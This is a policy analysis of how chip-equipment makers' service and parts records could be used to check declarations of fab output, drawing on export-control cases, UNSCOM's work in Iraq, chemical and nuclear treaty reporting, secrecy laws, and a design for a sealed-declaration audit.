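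The order also shows why a maker's files can be better than customs data for establishing what equipment a fab has. An implanter can't be operated safely without an outer enclosure and a unit called a factory interface. Applied had these made in Asia and sent them to SMIC from Singapore, while the modules came from Massachusetts or South Korea. Customs data from any one of these places would have shown only part of a machine. Applied knew which parts belonged together because its staff had to assemble and support the whole machine.

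BIS also reports that SMIC legally bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, or nearly $8 million each. All went into SMIC's fabs in China, and many are still operating, according to the order. Applied's service records would be an obvious source for that, but "many" is not a count of working machines or of the wafers they process.

The case has serious limits as a model for checking declarations. BIS had power over Applied because Applied is an American company, and BIS was investigating Applied's conduct, not SMIC's. SMIC didn't have to admit inspectors or hand over records. An international inspectorate would get similar access to equipment makers only if their home governments granted it.

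The investigation was also slow. The settlement came more than three and a half years after the last attempted shipment, in July 2022. A cheating fab could fill a secret data center with chips in under three months, so an investigation at this pace could help punish a cheater but would come too late to stop the cheating. Stopping it would require routine access to the records in place of much of the detective work.

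An agreement could borrow the settlement's use of audits. Besides paying the largest penalty the law allows, twice the value of the shipments, Applied agreed to several audits of its export compliance program and to certify the results to Bureau of Industry and Security officials every year. If an outside firm had regularly audited ASML's machine list, the company would have had better evidence to offer in Washington than its own statements.

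### What five companies told Congress

An inspector may not always need legal force to get data from equipment makers. In late 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives sent written questions to Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron about their business in China, and all five companies cooperated. A Dutch minister wrote to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that foreign lawmakers were free to ask private companies questions and that ASML could decide how to respond.

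*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, uses equipment makers' data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, including revenue from China and each company's thirty largest Chinese customers. The data were detailed enough to separate sales to state-owned companies and to companies on American restriction lists. For ASML, they also distinguished types of lithography machine.

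According to these data, Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, or 39 percent of the companies' worldwide revenue. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of that spending.

The most useful step for an inspector was comparing the makers' customer lists. Eight Chinese companies appeared in the top thirty on all five lists, and five of the eight were under American restrictions: SMIC, Yangtze Memory, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. The committee's leaders had named the last three in October 2024 as apparent members of a secret chip network run by Huawei, before the US government restricted them that December.

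The five makers specialize in different machines, so a company that buys heavily from all of them is probably equipping whole production lines. If a company that no government had declared as a fab operator ranked high on all five lists, inspectors would have good reason to visit. A single maker's list would be weaker evidence, because the buyer might be a research institute or a dealer.

Changes in the lists over time led the committee to suspect that Lam moved some sales from restricted companies to newer Chinese firms between 2023 and 2024, before the government restricted the newer firms too. The committee says it didn't investigate whether any company had broken the law.

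Nobody audited the data, and the committee states that it assumed the material was accurate. It also showed each company summaries of the relevant findings at several stages and considered the replies. That probably removed some mistakes, but it also let the companies argue for a more favorable interpretation. The figures also follow each company's own fiscal year. Lam's fiscal 2024 ended in June and ASML's in December, so a total for "2024" combines purchases from different 12-month periods. An inspector comparing several makers' records on one fab would need monthly data.

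Annual revenue by customer can't show how heavily a fab uses its machines, so the committee had to use other sources for China's output of AI chips. It cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, and another analysis that put production of the most powerful Ascend model alone at 800,000. The committee couldn't determine which estimate was closer to the truth from the sales data, even though the data came from five companies with 80 to 85 percent of the equipment market. To narrow the range, it would have needed at least the records of individual machines, and probably information about memory supply and the share of chips that work.

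### The "eyes and ears" allegation

A Chinese fab could reasonably object that its suppliers had given customer data to a rival country's legislature. In November 2025, a Dutch book about ASML made the more damaging allegation that the company had offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in Chinese fabs.

ASML rejected this in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025). It called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf factually incorrect and "significantly misleading". It also said it had told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate, and it reserved the right to take further action. No public document appears to confirm the offer, so outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. The company has presented itself differently in public. In a reply to the Dutch news program Nieuwsuur, ASML (2025) wrote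 that suppliers can't judge which Chinese chipmakers should face export controls, and that national security is a matter for governments.

A service engineer could plausibly notice something important, but a story that circulated in 2025 shouldn't count as a case of this. In the story, Chinese engineers took apart a DUV scanner to copy it, couldn't get it working again and called ASML, whose engineers then discovered what had happened. The story comes from unnamed sources, and neither ASML nor any government appears to have confirmed it.

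The allegation about the offer can do harm even if it's false. A fab's security staff can't know whether a visiting engineer reports to a foreign government, and the cautious response is to assume so. They might escort engineers everywhere, strip more information from log files, refuse remote sessions or train their own technicians to take over. Each precaution would leave less in the maker's records, and an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a fab was hiding wafers or protecting itself from spies.

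It also helps a declaring state dismiss unwelcome evidence as written on Washington's orders. An engineer who reported that a supposedly idle line was running could not prove that the report wasn't written on those orders, and would probably not be allowed back into the building.

Paid laser bills, signed acceptance tests and returned parts would survive this kind of attack better than an engineer's impression of how busy a fab looked, which people will believe only if they trust the engineer. An agreement could also remove the suspicion of spying by listing which entries the maker would pass on and giving the fab a copy of each. The engineer could then go on fixing machines without having to report anything else they saw.

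## What did supplier records contribute to weapons inspections?

Supplier records helped United Nations inspectors expose Iraq's biological weapons program in 1995. Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and the gap was too large to be an accounting error. Inspectors have had a harder time with less extreme cases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, honest governments report different figures for the same trade, and the export reports that nuclear inspectors receive can miss goods that a country makes itself or buys through smugglers.

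### Thirty-nine tons of growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check the declarations. Iraq claimed that its military biology work had never gone beyond basic research by ten people.

Growth medium is the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals need a little of it to diagnose infections, while a weapons plant needs tons. In 1988 TSMID, an Iraqi state purchasing office, imported nearly 39 metric tons. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted them nearly two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five years, and the hospitals would have used one ton at most in that time. UNSCOM set out its case about the shipment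 in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated April 10.

Hospitals normally buy medium in packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, but TSMID's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. TSMID had also bought only a few types, which were suited to producing anthrax and botulinum but didn't include the ones hospitals used most.

Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons unexplained. Iraq claimed that TSMID had ordered too much by mistake, and that the missing 17 tons had gone to hospitals in 1989 and been lost, along with the paperwork, in riots after the war. By this account, no medium had gone to any region without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had resupplied the looted hospitals, although tons of medium were available in good condition. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health had kept buying its usual small packages, including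 a few kilograms of two media of which TSMID had bought 2¼ tons only months before.

The United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) lists Iraq's changing declarations. Its October *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes the events around the later declarations.

| Date | What Iraq declared | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | No biological weapons | The Security Council demanded a declaration |
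| August 1991 | Limited research on three bacteria | The first biological inspection began |
| March 1995 | The medium was for hospitals | UNSCOM had learned of the import |
| July 1, 1995 | It had produced agents in bulk but put none in weapons | UNSCOM had reported the missing tons to the Security Council |
| August 17, 1995 | It had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads | The general who had run the weapons programs had fled to Jordan |

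UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the July admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence". According to the United Nations (2003), that evidence included information from former suppliers about equipment and growth medium. But Iraq was also bargaining, and in May its deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological question in late June if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. The supplier records made the hospital story untenable, but they didn't show what Iraq had done with the agents, and Iraq admitted to the bombs and warheads only after the general's defection.

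### How the inspectors got the figures

*Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reports that UNSCOM learned of the import only in late 1994, more than three years after inspections began. It says inspectors identified one supplier from the original packaging of medium they found in Iraq, and that the supplier told them which types it had sold and how much. In December 1994 UNSCOM also wrote to a handful of governments. The news agency JTA reports that Israel supplied documents showing sales of ten tons by a British company, Oxoid. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* attributes the full 39 tons to Oxoid and a Swiss company, Fluka Chemie. According to UNMOVIC, many of Iraq's suppliers didn't know what Iraq wanted their goods for.

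Iraq began forging records about its growth medium long before anyone asked about it. In June 1991 it moved large amounts of the medium to Kimadia, an organization under the Ministry of Health, together with forged import documents. In 1992 it had health departments sign fake receipts for medium it had used to make weapons agents. In 1995 it gave inspectors another set of papers, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. These forgeries covered only the Iraqi side of the sales, because the suppliers' files were in Europe, where Iraq couldn't change them. A foreign equipment maker's files have the same advantage over the records in a fab's own production software.

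Iraq also didn't know exactly what the suppliers had told the inspectors. According to UNMOVIC, this uncertainty led Iraq to make many useful disclosures, in which it named suppliers the inspectors hadn't known about.

In July 1995, after UNSCOM had published the missing tonnage, Iraq drafted a declaration with new figures for how much agent it had made and how much medium it had used. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures to account for the missing tons. Giving a fab a copy of every entry its suppliers pass on would create a similar problem, because a cheating fab would know which numbers its declaration had to match. Sending the copies after the fab had filed its declaration would avoid most of this problem.

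### What the suppliers couldn't tell them

A supplier's ledger records how much a customer received but not how much it used. If UNSCOM had assumed that Iraq used everything it bought in 1988, it would have overestimated consumption by a factor of more than two, because 22 of the 39 tons were still in their drums. An inspector who counts deliveries of etch rings without counting the fab's spares would likewise overestimate how many the fab had used.

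Even with inspectors counting drums, the balance wasn't exact. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts the missing amount at 20 tons rather than 17. The three-ton difference equals at least 15 years of hospital use. Either figure supported the argument that Iraq was hiding something, but the difference mattered a great deal for estimating how much anthrax Iraq had made. A former worker in the program told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that about 550 kilograms of medium declared "lost" had gone into undeclared anthrax. That is 1.4 percent of the 1988 import. In January 1999 UNSCOM still couldn't draw up a reliable balance for the biological program.

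Suppliers' files can also contain false information because the customer lied. Iraq named a false destination on the end-user certificate for a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, that was going to its weapons plant at Al Hakam. It also falsified the import information for spare parts for the plant's equipment. United Nations inspectors noted that no foreign contractor or supplier ever visited Al Hakam, which made these lies easier to maintain. Such lies would be much harder to maintain at an advanced fab, which the equipment maker's engineers visit regularly, though parts that the fab's own technicians fit would be easier to divert.

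Small purchases were harder to trace through bank records. Iraq usually paid for large orders with letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment once the supplier presents the required documents. For spare parts, accessories and other small orders, it often sent money to one of its embassies, which wrote the supplier a check. The share of purchases paid for through embassies rose steadily from 1987 to 1990, according to UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*. The ledger of letters of credit that Iraq later handed over was also incomplete, with gaps in its serial numbers where purchases were missing, including 69 from 1983.

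The suppliers' missile records had a different limitation because they left out what Iraq made itself. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles, and a former supplier provided serial numbers, which UNMOVIC considers critical to accounting for them. But Iraq was also making engines for Scud-type missiles, and to hide this work, it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 when it had destroyed 83. Similarly, an inspector who relied on foreign companies' records to assess a fab would miss its Chinese-made machines.

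Getting records from friendly governments could be slow. In January 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several of them to answer its questions about Iraqi purchases. The British government told Parliament in March 1998 that finding any earlier export licenses for growth medium would require searching the paper records of every license issued since August 1990, at disproportionate cost (Hansard, 1998). Equipment makers' databases should be much easier to search, but an agreement would still need to specify how long the companies must keep old entries.

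### When two honest governments disagree

Iraq's two sets of records disagreed because one side was lying, but trade declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention can disagree without either side lying. The convention's members declare their yearly imports and exports of listed chemicals, many of which have ordinary uses. Triethanolamine, for example, is used in cosmetics but can also be used to make a type of mustard gas.

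The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, compares the chemical transfers that exporting and importing countries declare. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, the OPCW uses totals for the previous calendar year. A difference counts as a transfer discrepancy only if it exceeds the threshold for declaring the chemical, which is 30 tons a year for triethanolamine (OPCW, 2022).

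Suppose one country declares exports of 500 tons of triethanolamine to another, which declares imports of 460. The 40-ton discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. A ship carrying 40 tons may have left in December and arrived in January, so the two countries counted the same cargo in different years. They may also disagree about whether to count chemicals in mixtures, or goods that pass through a free port on their way elsewhere.

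OPCW (2017) reviewed countries' explanations for their discrepancies in 2015. The most common causes were differences in how countries had implemented the treaty members' decisions. One of those decisions, adopted in 2008, set guidelines for reporting imports and exports, partly to make the figures more consistent. In December 2016 the members asked for more attention to the matter. The OPCW has since given countries a standard form for explaining discrepancies and expanded the advice on resolving them in its revised *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

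The percentage of chemical shipments with conflicting records would be a poor guide to spare parts, because it depends on the treaty's thresholds and on customs practice. The causes of those conflicts would apply more directly. For example, if a fab needs 1,200 etch rings a year and receives 100 a month, a December order that arrives in January changes the yearly total by 8 percent, which is more than the five percent discrepancy that a check on wafer starts would need to detect. A maker might also count a kit of parts as one item while the fab counts each part.

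Equipment makers could avoid much of this trouble by reporting individual deliveries instead of yearly totals. An inspector could then match the order number on the maker's invoice with the one on the fab's receipt and see when a late shipment had caused a discrepancy. There appears to be no public case of a transfer discrepancy leading inspectors to a secret chemical weapons program. Comparing the records may still deter cheating, but most of the work is sorting out paperwork.

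### Nuclear export reports

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material without discovering that Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium. This failure led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives the agency more information and access. About 140 states now have an additional protocol in force.

Under the protocol, a state reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials, such as centrifuge parts and nuclear-grade graphite, every quarter. Each report gives the quantity, the date and the place where the customer intends to use the goods. The importing state has to report a delivery only if the agency asks it to confirm the exporter's report.

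This produces less paperwork than the chemical system, so the agency can concentrate on deliveries that look odd. Its analysts check whether the equipment fits what the importing state has declared. For instance, a country that has declared no enrichment plant has no obvious reason to buy centrifuge rotors. The agency can then ask for confirmation and seek access to the site that received the equipment. An agreement on chips could treat scanners similarly, since there are few enough to track individually.

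The reports have not been much help against smugglers. In October 2003 Western governments, acting on intelligence, stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian company had made the parts for the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, and they had traveled through Dubai. Malaysia had no Additional Protocol in force, so it wasn't obliged to report the export. The list also leaves out most ordinary industrial goods, such as general-purpose machine tools, which a secret program can use to make its own parts.

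Export reports become less useful as a country learns to build its own equipment. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so inspectors can learn little from other countries' exports about how many it has. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol and withdrew other access to its centrifuge workshops. The IAEA later reported that it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made.

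For reactors with graphite cores, inspectors could use physical evidence that is much harder to falsify than an export report. The graphite contains traces of elements such as boron. Neutrons gradually change the proportions of the boron isotopes, so a sample shows how heavily the reactor has run over its lifetime. Scientists can estimate total plutonium production from it, often to within a few percent, and the operator can't alter the evidence without replacing the graphite. A supplier's ledger would show only that the graphite had arrived. Fabs have no established equivalent, partly because they keep replacing the parts that wear out. The closest may be the glass in a DUV scanner's lenses, which slowly becomes denser under laser light, but nobody seems to have tried to estimate a scanner's past output from it.

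### What would carry over to chips

The supplier records were strong evidence in Iraq mainly because the discrepancy was so large. TSMID had bought about 39 times what the hospitals could have used before the guarantee ran out. A fab that hid 1,000 wafer starts a month behind a declared 20,000 would use only 5 percent more parts than its declared output required. A fab that is supposed to be closed is the nearest equivalent to the Iraqi hospitals, because its legitimate needs are also tiny.

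A chip agreement would at least involve few suppliers. Inspectors could get most of the records on chipmaking machines from the five companies that answered Congress, though not the records on polishing pads, copied rings and some lasers. In Iraq, UNSCOM could get most of the growth-medium figures from two companies, but the country's chemical, biological and missile programs together had more than 200 foreign suppliers of major items.

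The home governments of those five companies would probably help to check a Chinese fab, but they might be less helpful if the fab were their own or an ally's. If the United States were the declaring party, the files of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA would be under its jurisdiction, and inspectors would have to rely more on ASML and Tokyo Electron. The agreement should probably include a duty to answer inspectors, since even a Security Council resolution didn't get every government to reply to UNSCOM.

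UNSCOM's power to demand answers would be the hardest to reproduce. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council kept an oil embargo in place while the inspectors worked. In August 1998 Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. The commission refused, because the Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure (United Nations). China and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution that would put them in Iraq's position.

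They might accept a narrower duty to explain a specific discrepancy by a deadline, perhaps on a form like the OPCW's. The inspectors would have to identify the parts, dates and quantities in question, which American officials didn't do when they accused ASML over EUV scanners in 2026. If the explanation was that the fab had kept the parts as spares, someone would need access to the storeroom to count them, just as UNSCOM knew that 17 tons were missing only because its inspectors had found the other 22.

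## What do secrecy duties forbid, and could a check respect them?

An equipment maker today could rarely give an inspector a fab's service records without the fab's permission. A treaty could remove most of the obstacles, because the relevant laws generally allow disclosures required by law or international agreement. The check would also need much less information than the records contain. An auditor could compare parts deliveries with the fab's declaration and report only whether the gap was too large, though that wouldn't help if the figures were false.

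### What a service file gives away

Chipmakers spend years working out their recipes, and they buy equipment from companies that also supply their rivals. An engineer who repairs an etch chamber at one chipmaker may be working at a competitor a few months later.

The sensor logs that an engineer copies to diagnose a fault include gas flows, pressures and times, which together make up much of a recipe. Even a part's lifetime and a wafer count, which look harmless, can together reveal how long a process takes. If a ring lasted 850 RF hours and the chamber processed 6,000 wafers in that time, the average etch took 8.5 minutes. If a year later the average is seven minutes, the fab has found a faster process, which is information its rivals would want.

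Fault reports can expose yield problems. Three service visits in a month for stray particles at the same step suggest that the fab is losing chips there, and a customer who knew this could bargain for a lower price. Acceptance tests show an expansion months before the fab announces it. Customers are harder to identify, but mask or batch names in a log sometimes show whose chips a machine was making.

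| Entry in the maker's files | What a rival could learn | Does a check on output need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and recipe names | How the fab makes a layer | No |
| Fault reports | Which steps are going wrong | Only if the figures don't match |
| Wafer counts | Output, and etch times if combined with RF hours | Yes, where the maker has them |
| Machine list and upgrades | Capacity and coming expansions | Yes |
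| Parts deliveries | Rough output | Yes, but only as totals |
| Mask and batch names | Customers | No |

The most valuable secrets are mostly in entries that the check can leave out. The exceptions are output and capacity, which the check is meant to assess.

### The TSMC secrets at Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Prosecutors said that from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information, including secrets about etching equipment for the 2-nanometer process (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026)). The aim was to improve Tokyo Electron's etch machines so that TSMC would approve them for 2-nanometer mass production, according to 謝 (2026) in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*.

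TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and three former TSMC employees to between two and six years. The Supreme Court made the two longest sentences final on July 30, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, which prosecutors had charged with failing to supervise Chen, received a suspended penalty and had to pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million, about $4.6 million in total.

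TSMC's own staff supplied this information, and none of it came from service records. Tokyo Electron said it found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached third parties. But the case shows that an equipment maker's employee can gain a lot from knowing how machines perform inside a customer's fab. A security manager at TSMC could reasonably worry that a visiting service engineer has the same motive and easier access.

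A second employee of the subsidiary, Lu Yi-yin, deleted images of TSMC's secrets. According to 謝, the files later reappeared for unknown reasons, and Lu told the company, which told investigators. Lu's appeal was still pending in July. An agreement that relied on makers' files would need to protect them from deletion by the makers' own staff.

The case also raises a legal problem for inspectors. The secrets in the company's storage fell under Taiwan's list of "national core key technologies", which covers chip manufacturing at 14 nanometers and below and the related equipment technology. Taiwan punishes unauthorized use of such secrets abroad. An equipment maker might break this law if it sent a foreign inspector detailed machine logs from an advanced Taiwanese fab without permission, but it could probably send a yearly total of etch rings legally.

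Taiwan also can't easily consent by treaty, because few states recognize it. There is a precedent for getting around this. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan isn't a member of the agency.

### Contracts and trade-secret law

Service contracts between leading fabs and equipment makers are rarely public, so their exact terms are unknown. A standard confidentiality clause lets the maker use the fab's information only to do the work and share it only with staff who need it. The clause usually allows disclosure when a law or court order requires it, often on condition that the maker warns the fab first.

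If the fab's government signed a treaty allowing the check, the contract would still bind the maker, because treaties generally bind states and not companies. To free the maker to disclose its records, the fab's government could require each fab to sign a waiver, which is simpler because the maker owes its duty of secrecy to the fab. Or the maker's home government could pass a law compelling disclosure, which would trigger the exception in the contract. An agreement should probably require both, so that a fab couldn't block the check by refusing to sign.

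The maker's warning shouldn't include the data themselves, since a fab that saw them before filing could adjust its declaration to match.

The five equipment makers that answered the US House committee in 2024 and 2025 disclosed their largest Chinese customers and the revenue from them. Either their contracts allowed this or they decided the risk was acceptable. But revenue by customer is much less sensitive than wafer counts by machine, so these disclosures are weak evidence of how the companies would treat a request for service data.

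Trade-secret law applies even where the contract has gaps. Under the EU's directive, information counts as a trade secret if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it. The number of etch rings a fab bought last year could qualify. The directive also treats a disclosure as lawful when EU or national law requires or allows it, so a law implementing the treaty would remove this obstacle in the EU.

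American law has a narrower exception, which protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee of an international inspectorate wouldn't count as such an official, so Congress would have to extend the exception to cover inspectors.

The auditor should also have a legal duty of secrecy, because a fab that gave its figures to someone with no such duty might later struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them. A chip agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on handling confidential information and its commission for settling disputes over breaches of confidentiality.

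### Data from machines in Europe

The EU's Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) has governed data from connected machines since September 2025. It applies to products on the EU market and to users in the EU, so it covers Intel's fab in Ireland but probably not a scanner that ASML builds in the Netherlands and ships straight to Taiwan or China. The Act neither protects the data from most of the world's advanced fabs nor prevents a check from using it.

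Where it does apply, it covers data that a machine generates and that its maker designed to be retrievable, such as wafer counts and sensor readings. A parts invoice or an engineer's typed report doesn't seem to fit that definition. Contracts and trade-secret law would still protect those records.

Under Article 4, the maker may use machine data only under a contract with the fab, and may not use the data to work out the fab's production methods or its use of the machine in a way that could harm the fab's commercial position. Estimating output from a wafer counter comes close to what this rule prohibits. The maker also may not pass the data to third parties except to fulfill its contract with the fab.

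A treaty would probably lift the second limit, but the implementing law should explicitly exempt legal duties to make data available from the ban on sharing. The text of the ban has no such exception. An explanatory recital states that the ban doesn't affect those duties, but recitals guide courts without being binding. The Data Act also leaves EU governments' national security powers untouched, which gives them a second legal basis.

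Article 5 may be more useful to an inspector than any exception. It lets a fab require the maker to send data from the fab's machines to a third party the fab chooses, at no charge to the fab and continuously where technically feasible. A European fab that wanted to prove its declaration could use this right to have ASML send wafer counts to an auditor, without a new treaty. The recipient would have to be in the EU and acting in the course of a business or profession, which fits an accounting firm better than an intergovernmental agency.

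The European Commission has proposed amendments that could narrow that route. They would make it easier for a maker to refuse a request if trade secrets might reach people connected to countries with weak legal protection, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A machine's data can contain the maker's secrets as well as the fab's, so ASML could perhaps refuse to give the data to an auditor that employed Chinese staff, even if the fab had asked it to. The same amendments would limit public bodies' demands for machine data almost entirely to emergencies, so governments couldn't use the Data Act for a routine check.

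On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their position on the package, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the wording could still change.

Article 32, the rule on foreign governments, binds only cloud providers and similar companies. If ASML kept service data on a European cloud and an American agency ordered the provider to hand them over, the provider could normally comply only under an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, the provider could comply only if the foreign legal system met several conditions, such as letting a court review the provider's objections. The article doesn't cover an order to ASML itself. An inspectorate that belonged to many countries also isn't a "third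 country" in the article's sense, so the EU would need to name it in the treaty.

### Data in China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies unless the Chinese authorities approve. In serious cases, companies that break this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

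Because Article 36 applies to data "stored" in China, it covers a service report that exists only on a server in Beijing, but not one that has already reached ASML's systems in the Netherlands. The law separately allows China to punish people abroad whose handling of data harms its national security, so sharing the Dutch copy still carries some risk. A treaty inspectorate may not count as a "judicial or law enforcement body", in which case Article 36 wouldn't apply to it, but no maker would want to risk relying on that.

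Consent by treaty would change this rule more easily than most, because Article 36 already requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined. If officials approved each transfer separately, they could let the reassuring ones through and delay the rest, so the treaty should grant standing approval for a fixed list of entries and treat a blocked transfer as a failed check. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already do something similar by presuming that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation.

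Individual engineers worry more about China's counter-espionage law than companies do. Since a revision in 2023, the law has covered documents and data "relating to national security and interests" as well as state secrets. It doesn't define those interests, so a prosecutor could argue that data on an advanced fab's monthly output is covered. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drugmaker Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage, with few details made public. Tokyo Electron's staff in China presumably know about the case.

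A general consent clause wouldn't be enough for engineers in China. They would need to know which entries they may record and send abroad, and Chinese law would have to state that doing so isn't espionage. It would be safer still for the equipment maker's head office to draw the totals from its own files, without asking anything of engineers in China.

In April 2026 China added rules on supply-chain security. In the translation attached to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, Article 13 lets the authorities act against anyone who collects supply-chain information in China in violation of other Chinese laws or rules. It therefore seems to add a reason to enforce existing bans rather than create a new one, although Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, describes it as a ban on unauthorized audits. An inspection that China had authorized by treaty and written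 into its own law wouldn't violate those laws or rules, so Article 13 wouldn't apply to it.

If China does not consent, the more serious threat to a maker is losing its customers. Articles 14 and 15 let China restrict the trade of foreign companies that help foreign measures against its supply chains or that interrupt normal business with Chinese firms. On the same day, China issued a second regulation, against "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states" (translation by the law firm Steptoe). The authorities can use it to ban imports from companies that don't comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

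ASML expected to earn about a fifth of its revenue in China in 2026, so it would be reluctant to hand over Chinese service data. Banning ASML's machines in response would hurt China's own fabs, so China is less likely to impose that penalty on ASML than on a maker whose products Chinese companies can replace.

Even with full Chinese consent, the makers might still need export licenses from their home governments to send technical data across a border. Secrecy law doesn't rule out the check in any country, but it makes a secret or one-sided check very risky for the companies involved and gives everyone a reason to move as little data as possible.

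### Comparing the figures without publishing them

The check described below assumes that the fab's government and the makers' home governments have all consented. No known agreement has used a check like it. The closest precedent is probably a device that American, Russian and IAEA experts developed around 2000 for nuclear weapons material. It measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed only a green or red light to indicate, for example, whether the plutonium inside exceeded an agreed amount. Inspectors got their answer without seeing the measurements, which could have revealed a warhead's design. The device never went into routine use.

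Before the year begins, the parties agree which part types to count, whether to count a delivery in the month it ships or the month it arrives, and how large a gap will trigger an inquiry. The fab also files the number of passes each wafer makes through each type of chamber, and files a new number within days if its process changes. This stops the fab from explaining a gap after the year ends by claiming that its wafers had needed a different number of passes all along.

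**Sealing the declaration.** After the year ends, the fab writes a declaration of its wafer starts and any change in its stock of spare parts. It seals the declaration with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, then publishes the string and keeps the declaration private. Anyone with the declaration can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly find a different document that gives the same one.

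The fab has to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. A declaration of monthly wafer starts is probably a whole number below 100,000, and without the random number a laptop could hash all of those in under a second to see which one matched.

Each maker seals its own totals in the same way on the same day. The fab and the makers send their documents to the auditor only after that, and the auditor confirms that each one matches its published string. A maker's employee who deleted an entry after that day could not change the sealed totals. The makers could also seal their records every month to protect them against most deletions during the year.

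Sealing the declaration is a limited safeguard because the fab already knows how many parts it received. A fab that bought 1,500 etch rings can work out before sealing which declaration would fit that number. It is uncertain about the other evidence, such as the wear a repair center measured on returned parts or the counter readings engineers took. The auditor should therefore use some of that evidence every year without saying in advance which.

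The makers' documents contain only totals by site and part type, which the auditor compares with the totals it expects. In the earlier ring example, the maker's total of 1,500 rings is 25 percent above the 1,200 the auditor expects.

With a verified baseline year, a reasonable threshold would be 7.4 percent (twice the combined error), and the auditor would flag the fab for exceeding it. Without one, the threshold would have to be about 36 percent, and the fab would pass.

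The auditor should flag gaps in both directions, because a fab that uses too few rings may be buying them elsewhere. If errors are normally distributed, an honest fab would fall outside the 7.4 percent range about one year in 22, so an agreement that covered twenty fabs would flag about one honest fab a year. A fab that hid 10 percent extra output would exceed the threshold in about three years out of four, but one that hid 5 percent would exceed it in only about one year out of four.

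The cheater could improve those odds if it knew the ring life the auditor was using. It knows how many rings it received, so it could then calculate how much it could hide without crossing the threshold. The auditor should keep the ring life figure secret, at least until the year's check is over.

The treaty's members learn only whether the gap exceeded the threshold. This protects the fab as long as nobody can repeat the question with a different threshold. Each answer could halve the range in which the gap might lie, so six answers would be enough to narrow a range of 0 to 64 percent to one percentage point. The agreement should therefore allow only one threshold and one answer for each fab and period.

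An inquiry has to start with steps that take little effort and don't accuse the fab, because honest fabs will sometimes be flagged. Late shipments and differences in counting cause many mismatches in other trade declarations, so the auditor should check for these causes first.

| Stage | What the auditor does | Who learns the figures | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rechecks entries with the fab and the maker, delivery by delivery | Only the auditor | 2 weeks |
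| 2 | Asks the fab to explain the gap and counts its spare parts | Only the auditor | 3 weeks |
| 3 | Reads wafer counters on a random sample of machines | Only the auditor | 4 weeks |
| 4 | Reports the size of the gap and any refusals | The treaty's members, who decide on an inspection | Set by the treaty |

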